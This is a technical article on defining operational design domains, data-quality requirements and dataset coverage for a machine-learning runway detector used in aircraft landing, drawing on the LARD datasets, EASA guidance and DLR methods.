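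The fourth restriction came from Google Earth Studio, the tool the team used to generate its images, which could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. The team judged these limits not to be critical and added them to the system-level ODD. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator to the generator and declared the restriction obsolete, but their published analysis of the data still relies on it.

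This reverses the usual direction of allocation, because the limits of an image generator helped determine when an aircraft could use the system. That is acceptable in a research study, and Cappi and colleagues say restrictions must go back to the system level for negotiation. In a real project, the system designers would have to decide who or what lands the aircraft at night.

### Projecting the runway onto the image

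Given a position inside the cone, the engineers can calculate where the runway will appear in the picture. A point on the ground with coordinates $(X, Y, Z)$ lands on the pixel $(u, v)$ according to

$$s\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix} = K\,[R \mid t]\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\Z\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The extrinsic matrix $[R \mid t]$ contains the camera's rotation and position, and converts ground coordinates into coordinates centred on the camera. The intrinsic matrix $K$ contains the focal length and the optical centre, and converts those into pixels. The factor $s$ is the depth of the point in front of the camera. For an object of width $W$ facing the camera at distance $D$, the width in pixels is roughly

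$$w \approx \frac{fW}{D}, \qquad f = \frac{N/2}{\tan(\text{field of view}/2)}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $N$ is the number of pixels across the image.

The second version of the dataset, which Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, describe, uses images 1,024 pixels wide with a field of view of 60°. This gives a focal length of 887 pixels, so at 3 NM a runway 45 m wide measures

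$$w \approx \frac{887 \times 45}{5556} \approx 7\ \text{pixels}$$

The original images were much sharper. *Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation* (Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) estimated the camera matrix from the known corners in the training set and obtained a horizontal focal length of about 3,408 pixels. At that focal length, the same runway is 28 pixels wide.

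The runway also appears heavily foreshortened. On a 3° approach, a runway 3 km long would be about 18 pixels tall in the newer images and 71 in the original ones. Cappi and colleagues considered a box of 25 × 25 pixels large enough for a person to detect a runway. The runway's box in the newer images, at 7 × 18 pixels, would have about a fifth of that area. However, Bougacha and colleagues chose their image size so that runways would still be recognisable from 6 km.

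The cone therefore does not fully describe what the detector receives, because two aircraft at the same point in it can supply images that differ fourfold in detail. Cappi and colleagues recognise that the calculation must include the focal length. The method then works well, because an engineer can derive and check limits on the runway's position and size in the frame and on the proportions of its bounding box.

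Read literally, however, the definition puts the near end of the cone 0.08 NM (148 m) from the aiming point, which is 300 m past the threshold. The aircraft would then be 152 m past the threshold and about 8 m above the runway, with the threshold and the piano behind the camera. An image taken there cannot show the whole runway, so the third restriction excludes it.

The original camera's view extends about 0.36 m to each side for every metre ahead. The camera must be at least 63 m before the threshold, or 363 m from the aiming point, to fit both edges of a 45 m runway into the frame. The restriction removes at least the last 215 m of the cone, about 4% of its length, even for an aircraft flying straight down the centreline.

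The generator probably measured distance from the threshold, which would mean the papers named the wrong reference point. An aircraft 148 m short of the threshold would have the entire runway in view, and Cappi and colleagues report no hidden corners in any synthetic image. In the newer version, Bougacha and colleagues remove the contradiction by measuring from the threshold and stopping 280 m before it.

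Many of the original images fall outside the cone for other reasons. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues from LAAS-CNRS, Thales, ONERA and other organisations found that only 7,868 of 12,212 training images (64%) were within all six ranges. Ducoffe and colleagues had generated positions by adding Gaussian noise to the centre of each range, and this noise has no cut-off, so some values fell outside it. Even if each value independently had a 93% chance of being in range, all six would be in range only about 65% of the time.

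### Four classes of visual concept

Geometry determines only where the runway appears in the image. For some conditions that affect how it looks, engineers can choose a measurable substitute. For example, if a system must work in mist and in bright sun, Cappi and colleagues would set ranges of image contrast and brightness, with a distribution that may differ between airports. They say each substitution must be justified, which is difficult because low contrast can result from mist or from a grey runway surrounded by grey ground.

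To describe the picture's content, the team asked how people recognise a runway and sorted the visible features, which they call concepts, into four classes.

| Class | Role | Examples for a runway |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | If one is absent, the object is not a runway | Four-sided shape, clear edge, main markings |
| Secondary | Supports the decision, but may be absent | Control tower, taxiways, parked aircraft, tyre marks |
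| Tertiary | Should make no difference | Colour of the vegetation, mountains, nearby buildings |
| Quaternary | Its presence shows that the object is something else | Cars, traffic signs or a central divider, which indicate a motorway |

The classes are meant to help engineers check the trained model as well as describe the domain. Explainability methods can estimate which parts of an image influenced a correct detection, and engineers can then look up which class those parts belong to. If the model used tyre marks, it must also work on a runway without them. If it used the surrounding vegetation, it has a bias, and the engineers should change the training data or retrain the model. The wolf-and-husky classifier would have failed this check because it relied on snow in the background, which is a tertiary concept. Engineers build the fourth class from the model's mistakes. When the model takes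 a motorway for a runway, they list the features that make it a motorway.

The scheme works best close to the runway. Cappi and colleagues acknowledge that markings become invisible at long range, leaving a motorway and a runway with the same primary concepts, a long shape and a clear edge. They propose the quaternary class as a remedy, but it looks unpromising at the available image resolution. The stripes of a piano are roughly 1.8 m wide, which at 3 NM is about one pixel in the original images and a third of a pixel in the newer ones. A car is about as wide as a stripe, so the features that would rule out a motorway disappear at about the same distance as those that would confirm a runway.

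The features that remain at that distance are mostly secondary. Cappi and colleagues expect an observer several kilometres away to rely on the runway's shape, the airport as a whole and its control tower. But by their definition, a secondary concept may be missing without affecting the result. Whether a feature is secondary seems to depend on the distance, so the list would need a separate version for each part of the approach.

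The image-level ODD sets firm limits for geometry, but it describes appearance only with a list of concepts that experts still have to interpret. When Cappi and colleagues examined LARD, they measured runway positions, box shapes, box sizes and distances, and mapped the airports. They did not count how often each concept appears, or define how visible a piano must be to be considered present.

### An open-ended list

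Nobody has shown that such a vocabulary can be complete. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), Koopman and Fratrik draw on their experience with autonomous vehicle projects to list what a safety case must cover. Their four headings are the ODD, the objects and events that the vehicle must respond to, its manoeuvres, and its handling of faults. The ODD heading includes slope, air density, icing, glare, vibration, electromagnetic interference, local customs and temporary changes to the road. They describe the list as almost certainly incomplete. When Koopman posted the ODD part online as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019) and asked what was missing, a reader suggested opportunities for malicious exploitation.

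Koopman and Fratrik argue that engineers must either handle each combination of factors or declare it outside the domain, because some combinations are dangerous even when each factor alone is harmless. Twenty factors with only two values each already give more than a million combinations. Engineers can't ignore a combination just because it is unlikely, since unlikely events happen often to some vehicle in a large fleet.

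Landing an aircraft is much simpler than driving on a city street, because there are no pedestrians and runway markings are standardized. But several of the listed factors still apply to a camera in an aircraft's nose, and specifying "clear daylight" does not rule them out. Even on a clear day, a low sun can shine into the lens, dirt can collect on it, and fresh paint can make the markings look different from those the detector learned.

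Citing Koopman and Fratrik, Cappi and colleagues concede that the list of parameters for a vision system could be infinite, depending on the level of detail. A longer list is not always better, because each new parameter needs a range, a distribution and data to cover it.

### The model's own domain

The second objection would hold even if the list were complete. Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a two-page position paper for the SAFECOMP safety conference, that people describe a domain in terms such as weather and markings, while a network processes arrays of numbers. The conditions in which the network performs well may therefore have little to do with the description. Their example is a detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They fear that testing against a domain built on human concepts will produce false confidence,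 because engineers will look for trouble in fog and rain and miss the cases that are difficult only for the model.

Ryan and McDermid report no experiment, but later work on runways gives their view some support. Dario and colleagues trained a small detector only on images inside the cone and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of other runways. It made an error on 20% of them, under a strict test of how well its box had to fit. Their published proportions imply an error rate of about 20% for images inside the cone and 22% for images outside, a comparison they do not make. For this detector, knowing that an image satisfied the six ranges barely helped predict whether the answer would be right.

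Bougacha and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the written limits of the ODD and what their two detectors could do. They defined an "Extended ODD" for runways where at least one parameter exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. They trained the first detector with only the runways inside the ODD as targets, and it still found 4,632 of the 8,178 extended runways in the test set, more than half. The second detector, trained with both kinds as targets, found 7,808.

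The same researchers rendered the same sets of aircraft positions with five image sources, including Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps and the flight simulator X-Plane. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane and poorly on every other source. The ODD was the same throughout, so the difference must come from textures, lighting and rendering, which the cone's ranges don't describe. I find this the most worrying of the three results, because a dataset from a single source could cover the cone perfectly and still teach the model to rely on that source's visual style.

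The ODD is still useful despite these findings, because it sets the requirement for where the detector must work. Dario and colleagues distinguish it from the model scope, the region where a particular trained model does work. It would be a mistake to treat coverage of the ODD as evidence that the model performs well throughout it.

Ryan and McDermid would keep the human description and use it to design the model. They would then examine the trained model to find its actual domain, and look for ways to manage the gaps between that domain and the description. They would retrain only if a gap poses a severe risk and no better mitigation exists. They are unsure whether this approach is feasible. One obstacle they mention is translating the model's internal representation into real-world terms that a safety analyst can use, which is the problem of the visual concepts in reverse.

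Their third point is that a stated operating limit has traditionally worked because a human operator understands the surroundings in roughly the same way as the designers, and can notice when conditions have changed. The detector lacks this understanding and may well return a confident box in mist. Something else, such as a pilot or a runtime monitor, must therefore enforce the limit, and it needs the right information to do so. Dario and colleagues adopted all four restrictions on the landing task but could check only the cone, because the dataset did not include weather or lighting.

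### Narrowing and revising the task

The usual response to the open-ended list is to restrict the task. Koopman and Fratrik point out that many vehicles will not have to handle every item if they can adopt a limited ODD. For landing, the restricted domain still has some practical value. According to Ducoffe and colleagues, today's automatic landing systems are expensive for airports to install and maintain, and crews use them only in bad weather because the systems reduce the landing rate. Ducoffe and colleagues also note that most accidents to non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing in good weather. A system for clear days could help prevent these accidents.

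But each restriction excludes real operations. The first version of LARD contained only airports with a single runway, while according to Bougacha and colleagues, airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Restriction also shortens the list of conditions without showing that the list is complete. For example, limiting operation to clear daylight excludes fog, a known factor, but doesn't address factors that nobody has identified.

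A second reply is to iterate. Cappi and colleagues describe their process as highly iterative: if engineers cannot express a condition in terms of images, or cannot find data to cover it, they may have to revise the system's domain or its architecture. The move from the first version of LARD to the second is a good example. Bougacha and colleagues concluded that the original cone produced unrealistic landings, and changed it as follows:

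- The lateral path angle narrowed to ±3°, while the vertical path angle widened to between −1.8° and −5.2°.
- The permitted roll now depends on the distance, from ±30° beyond 4,500 m to ±10° within 2,500 m of the threshold.
- The aircraft may be in the cones of several runways at once, and the detector must find all of them.

The second change is the kind of dependency between parameters that EASA asks for. The team kept the requirements for a piano and for good weather. It kept the weather requirement partly because some of its image sources can show only good weather, so the limits of the tools still affected the domain.

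The revision also showed that boundaries are hard to define precisely. The image sources place the same runway at slightly different coordinates, so an aircraft near the edge of the cone can be inside it in one source and outside it in another. In addition, a change in roll or pitch can alter the yaw relative to the runway. Bougacha and colleagues added tolerance margins to allow for both effects. The sign of the pitch angle is also inconsistent between documents, with a range of −15° to 5° in their paper and −5° to 15° in the presentation by Pagetti and colleagues.

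I think iteration is the most convincing reply to the open-ended list because the domain does not have to be right at the first attempt, although somebody has to notice the error. The same community built the dataset, found its faults and corrected them over about three years, with no aircraft waiting for approval and no system designers to negotiate with.

### Deriving the conditions from data

Instead of asking experts for the limits, engineers can try to infer them from records of operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a way to do this. The researchers, from DLR, treat every recorded operating condition $x_i$ as an anchor and surround it with a bell-shaped function, or kernel, that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

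$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the width of the kernel in each direction. The method then combines all $N$ kernels into a single score, the affinity:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

For example, if two anchors each give a new condition a value of 0.6, its affinity is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.84$. A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. Engineers use held-out records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10%.

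The algorithm also sets the kernel widths from the data. Anchors with close neighbours get wide kernels that bridge the gaps between them, and isolated anchors get narrow ones. If the engineers have examples of conditions that are definitely outside the domain, the algorithm shrinks the nearest kernels until the affinity at each of those points is low enough. The same data always produce the same domain, regardless of their order, which would help an auditor reproduce it.

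Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an experimental collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 and 385,925 anchors respectively. The true domain was already known in both cases, so they could check the result against it on a million test points. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the known domain, compared with 79% of all test points in the vertical case and 74% in the horizontal case. However, at the threshold chosen for 10% false exclusion, the method accepted only 59% of the valid test points in the vertical case and 46% in the horizontal case. It excludes regions missing from its data, and the recorded flights had never entered large parts of the permitted domain.

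The method also works for domains with holes. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical domain and compared their method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in the hole, while the kernels accepted 4%. That fell to 0.6% when the algorithm was given examples from the hole to avoid.

For an aircraft approach, deriving the domain from data could improve the geometric part of the ODD. Recordings of real landings would presumably show that steep banks occur only far from the runway, a dependency that Bougacha and colleagues had to write by hand. But Christensen and colleagues say that the derived domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes valid ones that never occurred. They present the method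 as support for expert judgement. Engineers also could not use the derived domain to check the dataset it came from.

The method also requires people to choose which parameters matter, because a kernel has no width until its dimensions are chosen. Using the pixels as dimensions would avoid that choice, but distances between images would then depend very little on the runway, which occupies about 0.01% of the pixels in a 1,024 × 1,024 image taken from 3 NM. Erasing the runway would barely move the image in that space, while a slight change in brightness would move it much further.

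## Setting data-quality requirements and choosing data sources

Engineers who have listed the parameters of an ODD still have to decide what a matching dataset looks like. A roll range of −10° to 10° determines which images they may use, but not how many they need, how to spread them over the range, where to get them or how precise the labels must be. Data-quality requirements (DQRs) specify these points, and a good one is specific enough that engineers can check whether a dataset meets it.

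### Four requirements for the runway detector

Cappi and colleagues set four DQRs for their runway detector, taking the definitions from a 2023 draft by the ED-324 committee.

| Requirement | Definition | Use in the runway study |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | How appropriate a data source is for its purpose, especially whether it can supply data of the specified quality | Compare the generator's images with pictures from a real camera |
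| Completeness | The extent to which a dataset covers the ODD by stated criteria | Cover the operating conditions and scenarios of the whole system |
| Representativeness | Coverage of each ODD parameter's full range, with values distributed as specified | Test the distribution of every image-level parameter |
| Accuracy | How faithful the data are to the real values, and how unambiguous | Choose labels precise enough for the task |

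A dataset can be complete without being representative. Suppose it has ten thousand images with the wings level and one image at each degree of roll from 1° to 10°. It is complete for roll if the criterion is one image per degree, but it is not representative of any domain in which aircraft bank regularly.

None of the four requirements includes a number. The one for representativeness asks only that the property "motivate extensive testing" of the distributions, which no dataset could fail. A checkable version needs a range, a distribution and an acceptance threshold. For the distance to the start of the runway, with the limits from the second version of LARD, it might read:

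- Every image shows the runway from between 280 and 6,000 m before the threshold.
- 26% of the images come from beyond 4,500 m, 35% from between 2,500 and 4,500 m, and 39% from closer in.
- Each share is within 2 percentage points of its target, and no 100 m interval is empty.

Each segment's target share is the fraction of the approach time that an aircraft flying at constant speed spends in that segment. The tolerance suits a test set of about 2,000 images, where chance alone would typically move a share by about 1 percentage point.

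LARD 2.0 would fail this requirement. Bougacha and colleagues planned ten images per segment for each runway, which puts a third of the images in each segment and leaves the farthest one about 7 points over its target. If the engineers had specified equal thirds, the same dataset would pass. Equal thirds are defensible too, because they supply more images from far away, where the runway is only a few pixels wide. Engineers can still estimate the error rate over a whole approach by weighting the rate $e$ that they measure in each segment:

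$$\hat{R} = 0.26\,e_{\text{far}} + 0.35\,e_{\text{middle}} + 0.39\,e_{\text{near}}$$

A plain average over the same images would give distant runways too much weight. The requirement must therefore state the distribution's purpose as well as its values.

### Tracing between the domain and the data

Cappi and colleagues interpret the draft ED-324 as requiring engineers to be able to trace from the ODD to the data and back. Engineers look for images that cover each range in the ODD, which exposes gaps, and look up the conditions each image represents, which exposes images that don't belong. Software engineers already make the same two-way check between requirements and code.

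An image can be traced back to the ODD only if someone recorded the conditions. The generator for LARD's synthetic images stores the aircraft's position and orientation, so Dario and colleagues could find that over a third of the original training images lay outside the landing cone. The dataset's real images come from online videos with no such record. Ducoffe and colleagues count them as inside the cone by definition, because they show commercial flights. Nobody can check this assumption frame by frame without knowing the camera and the aircraft's position.

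Bougacha and colleagues automated the backward trace for LARD 2.0. For each aircraft position, their program checks whether the aircraft is inside the approach cone of each runway that might be in view. The same image can be inside the ODD for one runway and outside it for another, so the engineers have to trace each pair of image and runway.

EASA also uses "traceability" to refer to the history of the data. An applicant should be able to trace each dataset back to its source and reproduce every operation performed on it. Even a simple operation can matter. For example, Google Earth Studio prints a watermark on its images, so LARD's users are expected to crop 300 pixels from the top and bottom before training, which removes almost a quarter of the height. If a runway corner were in one of those strips, the cropped image would fall outside an ODD that requires the whole runway to be visible.

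### EASA's objectives for data

One of the numbered objectives in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper covers writing the data-quality requirements (DQRs), and the DM series covers meeting them. Issue 2 is also the basis for the binding rules, according to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Write the DQRs for all data used in training, testing and verification |
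| DM-01 | Identify sources and collect data that match the ODD and satisfy the DQRs |
| DM-02 | Ensure that the labels satisfy the DQRs (for unsupervised learning, only the test set needs labels) |
| DM-03 | Define the operations that prepare the data |
| DM-04 | Define and document the cleaning and formatting |
| DM-05 | Where applicable, define and document how raw data become the model's input features |
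| DM-06 | Divide the data into separate training, validation and test sets |
| DM-07 | Verify the data against the requirements throughout the process |
| DM-08 | Confirm at the end that the ODD and the datasets were appropriate |

DA-04 goes beyond the four requirements in the runway study by also covering the origin of the data, protection against corruption and the independence of the three data sets. The suggested means of compliance add timeliness, the confidence that data still apply in the period of use. Timeliness matters for runways because airports renew and repaint the markings, so an old satellite picture may no longer match the runway.

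DM-08 is unusual because it reopens the ODD after the model has been built. Engineers can complete DM-08 only once they have verified the model on its target computer. By then they have seen the model's errors, so they are more likely to notice a parameter they left out of the ODD.

The DEEL workgroup disagreed about whether the training, validation and test datasets must all be representative or only the test set. EASA wants each of the three to be complete and representative. The draft ED-324 seems more lenient, since Cappi and colleagues report that for less critical applications, engineers should demonstrate the quality of at least the test set. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires all three to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. Engineers have to replace "sufficiently"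 and "to the best extent possible" with numbers in a DQR.

The test set supplies the final evidence, so it must meet further conditions. In safety-related applications, EASA wants it to share no data points with the other sets, although the agency may accept some overlap where less is at stake. This condition is weak for images, because two video frames taken a fraction of a second apart are different data points but show almost the same thing. LARD applies a stricter rule by taking its synthetic test images from airports that do not appear in the training set.

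EASA also says that the test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate an existing high-fidelity model. The exception does not apply to a runway detector, which has to work on real runways.

### How LARD was built

When Ducoffe and colleagues began their work, they knew of no public dataset of runway images taken from approaching aircraft. Companies such as Daedalean had trained runway detectors but had not disclosed the networks or the data. Filming and labelling enough real landings would have cost too much, so the team generated most of its images with Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders views from satellite pictures.

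Someone first records the latitude, longitude and altitude of a runway's four corners by hand. A script then picks aircraft positions and writes a scenario file, which Google Earth Studio uses to render the views. A second program labels each image by projecting the corners onto it, so the corners need to be recorded only once per runway, however many images are generated.

The team also asked the owners of online landing videos for permission to use them, extracted frames and marked the corners by hand. This was slow, and the dataset contains only 103 such images.

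| Part of LARD | Images | Runways | Airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, training (synthetic) | 14,433 | 32 | 16 |
| First version, test (synthetic) | 2,221 | 79 | 40 |
| First version, test (real) | 103 | 38 | 36 |
| LARD 2.0 (synthetic) | about 110,000 | about 980 | 260 |

The number of training images is uncertain. Dario and colleagues used 12,212, which is 2,221 fewer than the figure of 14,433. The synthetic test images also number 2,221, so one of the two papers has probably added or subtracted these images by mistake. The test set's total is also inconsistent, since the paper gives it as 2,315 but the two parts sum to 2,324.

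The first version of the dataset had about 450 training images per runway, which was a compromise. With thousands per runway, many would be near-duplicates and the model might memorise them. With a few dozen, the dataset would contain fewer extreme positions, and the team would have to annotate many more runways to reach the same number of images.

Bougacha and colleagues later aimed for broader coverage. They started with the world's 300 busiest airports and planned 30 images per runway from each of five sources: Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. Their count of 980 runways probably treats the two landing directions of each strip as separate runways, as their sample file does for Toulouse. They used half the airports for training and half for testing. They also had to correct the runways' corner coordinates separately for each source.

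The increase in runways matters more than the increase in images, because five renderings of the same aircraft position give a detector five visual styles but only one runway and one viewpoint.

### When the source limits the domain

If a dataset fails a requirement, engineers can collect more data, find another source or narrow the ODD. Narrowing the ODD takes the least work, and it makes the dataset pass without changing any images. When Cappi and colleagues restricted the ODD to clear daylight to suit Google Earth Studio, the dataset's lack of fog was no longer a defect.

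Under EASA's guidance, a restriction of this kind is a derived requirement. The applicant has to report it to the system level under objective DA-08 and document its effects under DA-09.

Although its tool is more capable, LARD 2.0 keeps the weather restriction on its operational design domain, partly so that Bougacha and colleagues could compare all five sources on equal terms.

LARD 2.0 also has limits that are not stated in its ODD. The team dropped 40 of the 300 airports because the satellite pictures were too poor. The plan would have produced roughly 147,000 images, but about a quarter of them are missing from the dataset, including nearly 40% of those from Bing Maps. The team rejected images in which the aircraft would have been inside a hillside, the runway surface rippled, or the markings were degraded or missing.

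Each rejection was reasonable, since a detector trained on bad images learns the wrong thing. But the rejected images are unlikely to be a random sample. Airports surrounded by hills probably lost more images than those on plains, and a runway with worn paint could look like a rendering fault. The ODD does not exclude these airports, and aircraft will still land at them. The team needs to compare the rejected images with the accepted ones to check whether cleaning the data has left a gap.

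### The gap between synthetic and real images

Source suitability is the least settled of the four requirements. Cappi and colleagues write that engineers need a rationale and a verification activity before accepting synthetic images, but leave both to future work. As evidence, they show a real landing picture beside synthetic copies of the same view, which look similar apart from the weather. Ducoffe and colleagues warn that Google's tool may introduce biases that users cannot see, because Google does not disclose how it combines and adapts satellite pictures.

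Ducoffe and colleagues compared the geometry of the real and synthetic images. In both, most of the boxes around the runways are 0.5 to 1.5 times as high as they are wide. The runways in the real images tend to appear lower and further to the right, probably because the cameras were in the cockpit rather than the nose. The comparison does not cover texture, light or lens effects, and the paper reports no detector results.

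The dataset can be used to study the gap between synthetic and real images, because five of the training runways also appear in the real test images. Engineers can train a detector on synthetic images of these runways and compare its scores on synthetic and real images of them. Since the runways are the same, any drop in score must come from differences between the images. The drop could still have several causes, because the real images also differ in camera, viewpoint, resolution and weather.

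The sample is also too small for a safety argument. Even if a detector found the runway in all 103 real images, and the images were independent, engineers could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 3% of runways. Some runways appear in several images, so the images are not fully independent. Counting each of the 38 runways once raises the limit to about 8%.

For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues measured the gaps between synthetic sources by training eleven detectors that differed only in their training images, then testing each one on images from every source. Five detectors were each trained on a single source, five were each trained on all sources but one, and one was trained on all five.

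The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. Among the single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth Studio did best, perhaps because that tool combines satellite pictures with three-dimensional buildings. ArcGIS and Bing Maps both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, and a detector trained on either one worked well on images from the other but less well on images from the simulators.

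The detectors trained on four sources are the most useful guide to how a detector might perform on real images, because the source left out of training can stand in for reality. They scored closer to the detector trained on every source than to the single-source detectors. So varied training images help a detector handle a style that was absent from its training.

These results may not carry over to a real camera, because all five sources show clear weather through an ideal lens, and some of them closely resemble each other. Glare, vibration or dirt on the glass can make a real image differ from all five at once. The experiment supports using several sources for training, but it cannot replace a test on real images.

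A better test would pair each real picture with a synthetic one from the same position. The LARD 2.0 generator makes this possible because it accepts recorded flight paths, including those from ADS-B, the signal aircraft use to broadcast their position. Engineers would also need the aircraft's orientation and the details of its camera, which an applicant could record on its own test flights. They could then change the camera, lighting and weather in the synthetic copy one at a time to see which accounts for the detector's errors.

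### Weights trained on other data

So far, the DQRs have covered data that the engineers chose. But many vision models do not start from random parameters. Developers take a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of photographs and continue training it on their own images. In its simplest form, the training algorithm takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$ from the starting parameters $\theta_0$:

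$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \hat{R}(\theta_t)$$

The DQRs apply to the images used to compute the average loss $\hat{R}$ but not to the data that produced $\theta_0$, although the finished model depends on both. Developers often freeze the early layers of the network, which detect edges and colours, so the final parameters in those layers are the same as in $\theta_0$.

The runway detectors may well be an example. Bougacha and colleagues trained their detectors with Ultralytics, a software framework that also supplies networks already trained on photographs of everyday objects. When describing the experiments, they do not state which starting parameters they used. LM-02, one of EASA's objectives for the learning process, would require an applicant to specify those parameters.

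In Issue 2, how EASA's data objectives apply to a ready-made model depends on whether the applicant retrains it. If the applicant uses the model as it is, the data objectives apply only to a test set. The supplier's documentation can count towards several objectives for the learning process, but if it is not good enough, the applicant has to meet those objectives itself. If the applicant retrains the model, which EASA calls transfer learning, DM-01 to DM-07 apply almost as they would for a new model, but only to the new data.

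Three more objectives cover the original model. RU-01 requires an impact assessment that includes checking whether the old and new ODDs are compatible. RU-02 requires an analysis of whether the model suits its new purpose. RU-03 requires an analysis of the model's unused functions, which the applicant must prepare to deactivate.

These objectives fit a model that another aviation company developed for a similar task, but they fit a general vision network poorly, because a collection of web photographs has no ODD to compare with a landing cone. Unused functions are also hard to deactivate. Engineers can remove the outputs for cats and bicycles, but the layers that helped to recognise cats now help to recognise runways.

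One argument for accepting such weights is that a good test set measures how the finished model performs, regardless of how it was trained. The objection, as in the DEEL workgroup's debate, is that the process loses a layer of verification. Here, the applicant may also be unable to inspect the original data.

Pretrained weights can also undermine the test. EASA wants the test set to share no data with the training set, but nobody can show this if the supplier does not disclose what the network was trained on. LARD's real test images come from public videos, which could easily be part of a large training set collected from the web. An applicant could avoid the problem by testing on images that it recorded on its own flights after the supplier released the weights.

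## Checking that the dataset covers the domain

Once engineers have an ODD, data-quality requirements and a dataset, they have two questions to answer about completeness. The first is whether the ODD lists every condition that matters, and the second is whether the dataset covers the ODD as written. Engineers can answer the second by counting images. They can't answer the first this way, because a condition missing from the ODD, like temperature in the take-off example, is also missing from the count.

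For objective DM-08, EASA expects the test set to cover the whole ODD with the necessary level of completeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that EASA does not explain how to establish that level. It only suggests approaches, such as dividing the parameter space into small boxes and checking how much data each box holds.

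### Dividing the domain into cells

The basic method has four steps:

1. Divide the range of each parameter into bins, such as ten bands of distance to the runway. One bin from every parameter makes a cell.
2. Remove the cells that cannot occur or that the ODD excludes. LARD 2.0 allows steep banks only far from the runway, for example, so cells that combine a steep bank with a short distance drop out.
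3. Put each image in its cell and count the cells that contain at least one image.
4. Collect data for the empty cells and count again.

Synthetic data make the last step much easier, because engineers can generate an image for a particular cell. A company that relies on test flights has to wait for the right weather and light.

The difficulty is the number of cells. The landing cone has six parameters, which at ten bins each form $10^6$ cells, or one million. Suppose the engineers add five parameters for weather and lighting (visibility, cloud, rain, sun height and sun direction) with five levels each:

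$$10^6 \times 5^5 = 3.125 \times 10^9$$

LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images, but it shows the same aircraft positions in up to five visual styles. The plan contained about 29,400 different positions. Even if each were in a different cell, they would fill less than 3% of the million cells and about 0.001% of the 3.1 billion. The synthetic test set from the first version, with 2,221 images, could fill at most about 0.2% of the million. These figures treat all runways as alike, and making the runway a parameter would multiply both cell counts by about 980.

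Covering every cell by random collection takes far more images than there are cells, because many images fall in cells that already have one. Getting at least one image in each of $n$ equally likely cells takes about $n(\ln n + 0.58)$ images on average, or roughly 14 million for a million cells.

### Covering pairs and triples instead

Software testers have long faced the same growth in combinations, and often require only that every pair or every triple of values occur together in at least one test. If pairs were required for the landing system, every distance would have to occur with every roll angle, but not with every combination of roll, pitch and yaw.

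| What the data must contain | Six landing parameters | With weather and lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Every bin of every parameter | 60 | 85 |
| Every pair of bins | 1,500 | 3,250 |
| Every triple of bins | 20,000 | 73,750 |
| Every full combination | 1,000,000 | 3,125,000,000 |

The number of images needed is even smaller, because each image covers many combinations. With eleven parameters, one image covers 55 pairs and 165 triples. Covering all the triples takes at least 1,000 images, since any three of the landing parameters have 1,000 combinations. A dataset the size of LARD 2.0 should be large enough, if its image sources could vary the weather.

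The weaker criterion assumes that two or three conditions are enough to trigger any failure, which is risky for a vision model. Glare from a low sun depends on the sun's height and direction, the cloud cover and the aircraft's yaw, so a dataset could contain every combination of three conditions and still have no image with glare.

Pair coverage can also make a dataset look better than it is. A dataset that covers the six landing parameters perfectly but has only one kind of weather and light would contain 1,810 of the 3,250 pairs, or 56%, while filling only 0.03% of the cells.

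### DLR's trial on a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues, from DLR, keep the strict criterion and try to reduce the number of cells instead. They define coverage as

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced, covered}}|}{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}|}$$

where $\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}$ is the set of cells left after the reduction. The data are complete only when $r_{\text{cov}} = 1$.

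Before dividing parameters into bins, engineers merge related ones where they can, such as precipitation type and intensity. They then examine how the remaining parameters depend on each other. They remove combinations that, for physical reasons, can't occur or can't matter, but they need the authority's agreement to remove combinations that are only rare in the records. Finally, they choose the bin sizes, using finer bins for parameters with more influence on safety.

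The team tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches.

| Parameter | Range | Bins | Bins after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height difference | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
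| Previous advisory | Nine values | 9 | 1 |
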